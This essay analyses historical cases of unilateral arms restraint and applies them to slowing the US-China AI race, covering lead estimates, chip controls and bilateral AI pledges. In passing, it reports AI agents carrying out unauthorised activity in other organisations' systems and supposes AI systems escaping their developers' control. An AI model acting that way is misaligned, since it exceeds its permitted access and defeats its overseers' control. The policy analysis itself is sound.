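A customer can sue a company that breaks a contract, and California can fine a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but no court can punish the United States or China for breaking a promise of restraint. When one state holds back, its rival must judge from what it can observe whether the restraint is real, and the main deterrent to cheating is how the other state might respond. Nuclear powers have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, and several times one of them has held back without waiting for its rival to do the same.

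### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out a method for one state to make the first concession in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He had told a disarmament meeting the year before that "every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought concessions might be reciprocated too.

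He called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a conciliatory step in advance and invites the other side to reply, but takes the step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, yet large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. If not, it can reverse the step with little loss. Each step is therefore a temporary unilateral commitment, but whether the series continues depends on the rival's response.

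Some invented numbers illustrate the advantage of starting small. Suppose a state gains 5 from offering a full package of concessions if its rival matches it, and loses 10 if the rival exploits it. The state should offer the whole package at once only if the chance of a match is above two thirds. If it can offer a tenth of the package first, it risks only 1 to find out whether the rival will match, and the first step is worthwhile if the chance of a match is above one sixth.

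This assumes that if a rival matches the first step, it will also match the later ones. The rival could instead match the easy steps, gain goodwill, and stop when further steps would harm its interests.

### Five times when one side moved first

| First mover | What it gave up | What the rival could check | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | Nuclear tests | Most tests, but not preparations for them | Finished its own tests, then stopped too |
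| United States, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Almost everything | Signed a treaty eight weeks later |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | Very little | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
| United States, 1991 | Most of its deployed short-range nuclear weapons | Some withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads | Announced similar cuts eight days later |
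| United States, 2022 | Destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | Almost everything | Made no such pledge |

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after it had finished one series of tests and just before the United States was due to begin another. The United States went ahead with its series, then stopped at the end of October, as did Britain. After two last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries refrained from testing for almost three years, though no treaty required it. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it tested a bomb the next day. Over the following two months it exploded dozens more, including the largest ever, in a series it had prepared while the moratorium was still in force. The United States took two weeks to resume testing underground and almost eight months to begin a new series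 in the atmosphere. A country that pauses in good faith can therefore lose time even if it sees the first breach immediately, because its rival may have prepared in secret.

In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. This conditional commitment was easy to check because fallout from such tests drifts across borders. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell them from earthquakes. According to Bunn, each side also cut its production of material for nuclear weapons, its defence budget and its front-line troops in Central Europe. However, the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had badly frightened both governments, and they had already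 agreed to hold talks on testing. Kennedy's step probably sped up an agreement that both sides had begun to want. The treaty didn't end testing, and most American nuclear tests took place after it.

The Soviet response to President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is the clearest case of one state exploiting another's restraint. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a convention that banned the weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

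Yet the United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons first. Nixon's advisers had concluded that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed biological ones. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the American programme was continuing in secret, just as theirs was. If so, the renunciation failed to reassure the Soviet Union partly because its officials couldn't see that the programme had ended.

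The 1991 exchange looks most like what Osgood had in mind. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, remove others from its ships and take its bombers off alert. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev matched Bush's list almost item by item and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. His quick, specific reply is good evidence of reciprocation. But the failed coup in Moscow that August had given both leaders the same reason to gather up scattered warheads, and the weapons had lost much of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Nobody inspected the cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't completed them.

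In April 2022, five months after a Russian test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from the ground at satellites. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and it could still test its missiles without hitting one. Dozens of countries made the same pledge, but none of them had ever carried out such a test, so they had nothing to give up. In December, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution supporting the pledge. Of the only other three countries that had carried out such tests, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained.

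### How far these cases can be trusted as a guide

These cases are famous successes and one famous betrayal, so they can't show how often states reciprocate restraint. People remember them because something dramatic followed, and steps that nobody answered are easier to forget. In August 1985, for example, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests after about 18 months.

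Leaders also choose when to go first, and they usually do so when they would give up little. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 just after finishing a series of tests, and in 1969 and 1991 the United States gave up weapons it no longer thought it needed. None of the five steps endangered a lead in the technology that mattered most at the time. The cases are therefore better evidence about small steps that give up little than about slowing the development of advanced AI, which both governments regard as central to their future power.

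In the successful cases, the rival already had its own reasons to want the same outcome. Good visibility helped it act on those reasons and made cheating harder to hide, but inspection alone doesn't explain the results. Russia and China made no pledge on anti-satellite tests, even though both sides could observe them. Much of what the two leaders promised in 1991 still happened, although nobody could inspect the cuts properly.

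### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Much of the American debate about AI restraint depends on how far ahead the country is. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes from his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that any slowdown in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". He meant their lead over authoritarian states, above all China. He argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them and endanger national security.

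Others think that even this much restraint is too risky. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues that the United States could always have caught up with the Soviet Union by building missiles faster, but that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who reasons that better AI builds better AI, so the leader keeps pulling away. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so Brose has a commercial interest in this argument, but he describes the same recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

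Chinese developers have not been falling further behind, though they should have been if leads compounded like this. But AI has only recently begun to do much of the work of AI research, so their record so far doesn't rule out a leader pulling away later.

Suppose that the lead is measured in days of progress at the leader's usual speed, which counts as 1. The time before the follower draws level is then

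lead / (follower's speed − leader's new speed).

If the leader is 93 days ahead and the follower moves at the leader's normal speed, the leader can stop for 93 days or run at half speed for 186 before the follower catches up. Amodei's limit is this simple case. But if the follower slows to 60% of that speed because it has fewer American advances to copy, a leader at half speed stays ahead for 930 days, about two and a half years, and a leader at 60% is never overtaken.

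How fast China would move if the United States slowed down therefore matters as much as the present gap, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built with China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Gan similarly assumes, in the two-country model described earlier, that a follower slows down as it runs out of the leader's advances to absorb.

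Distillation also means that restraint in deployment and restraint in development can have opposite effects on the American lead. A Chinese company can't distil an American model it has no access to, so delaying a release may protect the lead, even though the American company loses sales. Delaying research, however, gives Chinese companies time to catch up.

### Estimates of the lead

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score on an index of capabilities that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

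| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model at cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Total AI computing power, United States to China | About 9 to 1 |

The Mozilla figure appears in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lead is thus longer for cyber tasks, where recent AI incidents have done the most harm, at 6-7 months rather than 4.

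These gaps are between public models. American companies have much stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may have some too, so the real lead could be longer or shorter. The measured gap also grows every day until the next Chinese release and then drops, which is why Kimi's was 64 days in early November and 93 a month later. Anthropic's six-week delay reduces only its own lead over China, since the other American companies haven't announced similar delays.

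In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead in computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could therefore cut its research computing to 29% of the current level and still match the Chinese company's speed. At 57%, it would have twice the Chinese company's computing power and move about 1.4 times as fast, gaining almost five months of Chinese progress every year.

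National totals can mislead, though. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need as many chips as the United States, only enough in one place for one company to match the Americans. Suppose China pooled all its AI chips while the United States split nine times as many equally among five companies. Each American company would have 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, and by the square-root rule would do research only about a third faster. CSIS adds that pooling may become less effective if the largest training runs come to need millions of chips.

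### Shared danger and chip controls

Parrack also doubts that racing is faster. He says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise hand China much of the American lead overnight. These are reasons to slow down even if China doesn't, but they support a modest slowdown much better than a long one.

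Many safety measures barely slow a company. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the concrete measures that safety advocates want at perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with America's advantage over China of about ten to one in computing power. That estimate covers tests and paperwork but not a pause, which most of its supporters want only if China pauses too.

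The argument about the lead also assumes that the winner will control what it builds. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. An AI system that escaped its American developer could harm China as well, and one that escaped a Chinese developer could harm the United States. If both governments thought this likely enough, the race would be a stag hunt.

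There is little sign yet that Beijing sees it this way. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having similar doubts about racing. And in many of the models of unequal contestants, the weaker contestant speeds up when the stronger one slows down.

Chip controls could limit how much China speeds up. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. Such controls would lower the follower's speed in the formula above, which would let the United States slow down for longer. Anthropic also argues that a well-defended lead in computing power would make China more likely to discuss safety.

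But the controls make the offer look less friendly. Two days after the essay appeared, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had attacked it. Osgood's method depends on a rival seeing a step as a real concession, and China has reason to see this plan as an attempt to lock in an American lead. Amodei repeated in November that the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two aims are compatible, since Kennedy halted tests without giving up any missiles. But the United States would still need to offer something that China values. Relaxing the controls is the obvious candidate, but it is a bad first step because nobody can take back chips that have already been delivered.

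### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The two governments have discussed human control of AI several times, with different amounts of detail on paper.

| Meeting | What they announced | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Similar statements by both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Nearly identical statements by both governments |
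| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to the US, humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI | No known text, only a US official's remarks |

In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first statement of this kind, and it was probably easy to agree on because neither country is known to want a machine to make that decision. It included no way to check whether either side complies.

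The September agreement gave the United States and China practical ways to communicate about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced it after Xi's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither text limits what either country may build, and neither, as quoted, defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

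According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The broader military promise comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The news reports of that agreement rest on his remarks, not on a published text. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has explained how the agreement will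 work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The details matter because "involved" is vague. An officer who has an hour to approve 500 targets chosen by an AI system has about seven seconds for each, so the officer is involved in every decision but can't review many of them properly. A state could keep Bessent's version of the promise and still let machines choose nearly all its targets.

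### The United Nations tests the pledges

The day after Bessent's interview, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. They did not decide whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have both opposed a binding treaty.

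If Washington meant what Bessent described, it should give up little by accepting a binding rule that kept people involved in attacks, especially if China accepted the same rule. American opposition to a binding treaty suggests that Washington wants to remain free to attack without human involvement. A less damning explanation is that it intends to keep humans in control but doubts that its rivals will. A treaty it couldn't verify would then restrain only honest governments, as the biological weapons convention did. Verification would be difficult because a weapon that needs a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

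The talks on the new rules will give both governments a chance to show which explanation is right. A state that wants its pledge to be credible could propose a definition of human control that requires a minimum time for review, or records that an inspector could examine after an attack. If a state opposes every definition precise enough for others to tell when it has broken its pledge, it probably doesn't intend the pledge to restrict it much.

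### Where a state could go first

Under Osgood's test, a first step should require little sacrifice from the state that takes it and be clear to the rival. Some steps in AI meet both conditions, but the ones that would slow a race most do not.

| Unilateral step | Cost to the state | What the rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Report its own AI incidents through the new channel | Embarrassment and some secrets | The report, and sometimes the incident itself |
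| Publish its safety tests of released models | Small | The results, which it could try to reproduce |
| Keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Small | Almost nothing |
| Stop building the largest data centres | Very large | Construction sites, from satellites |
| Require a person to approve every attack | Possibly large in a fast battle | Almost nothing |
| Slow down research that uses AI to improve AI | Very large | Almost nothing without inspectors |

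The incident channel is the best place to start. The United States could use it to tell China whenever an American company's agents entered Chinese systems, before China found out for itself, and invite China to do the same. If China never reported anything, the United States would lose little and learn something about how far China would reciprocate.

Slowing AI research is a much harder promise to make between states. American companies already fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to domestic rivals. They would hardly give Chinese inspectors the same access, and China would object to American inspectors for the same reason.

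A series of graduated steps needs something between publishing test results and slowing research, because the two are far apart. A state could, for example, switch off a named data centre for 30 days and invite its rival to do the same. Infrared satellite images could help show whether the cooling systems were running, and the state could switch everything back on if the rival didn't respond. The rival still couldn't be sure that the work hadn't moved to another building, so the shutdown would prove little about the overall pace of research, but it would show that the state was willing to let expensive chips sit idle. A larger shutdown of most of a country's biggest sites would leave much less room to move the work.
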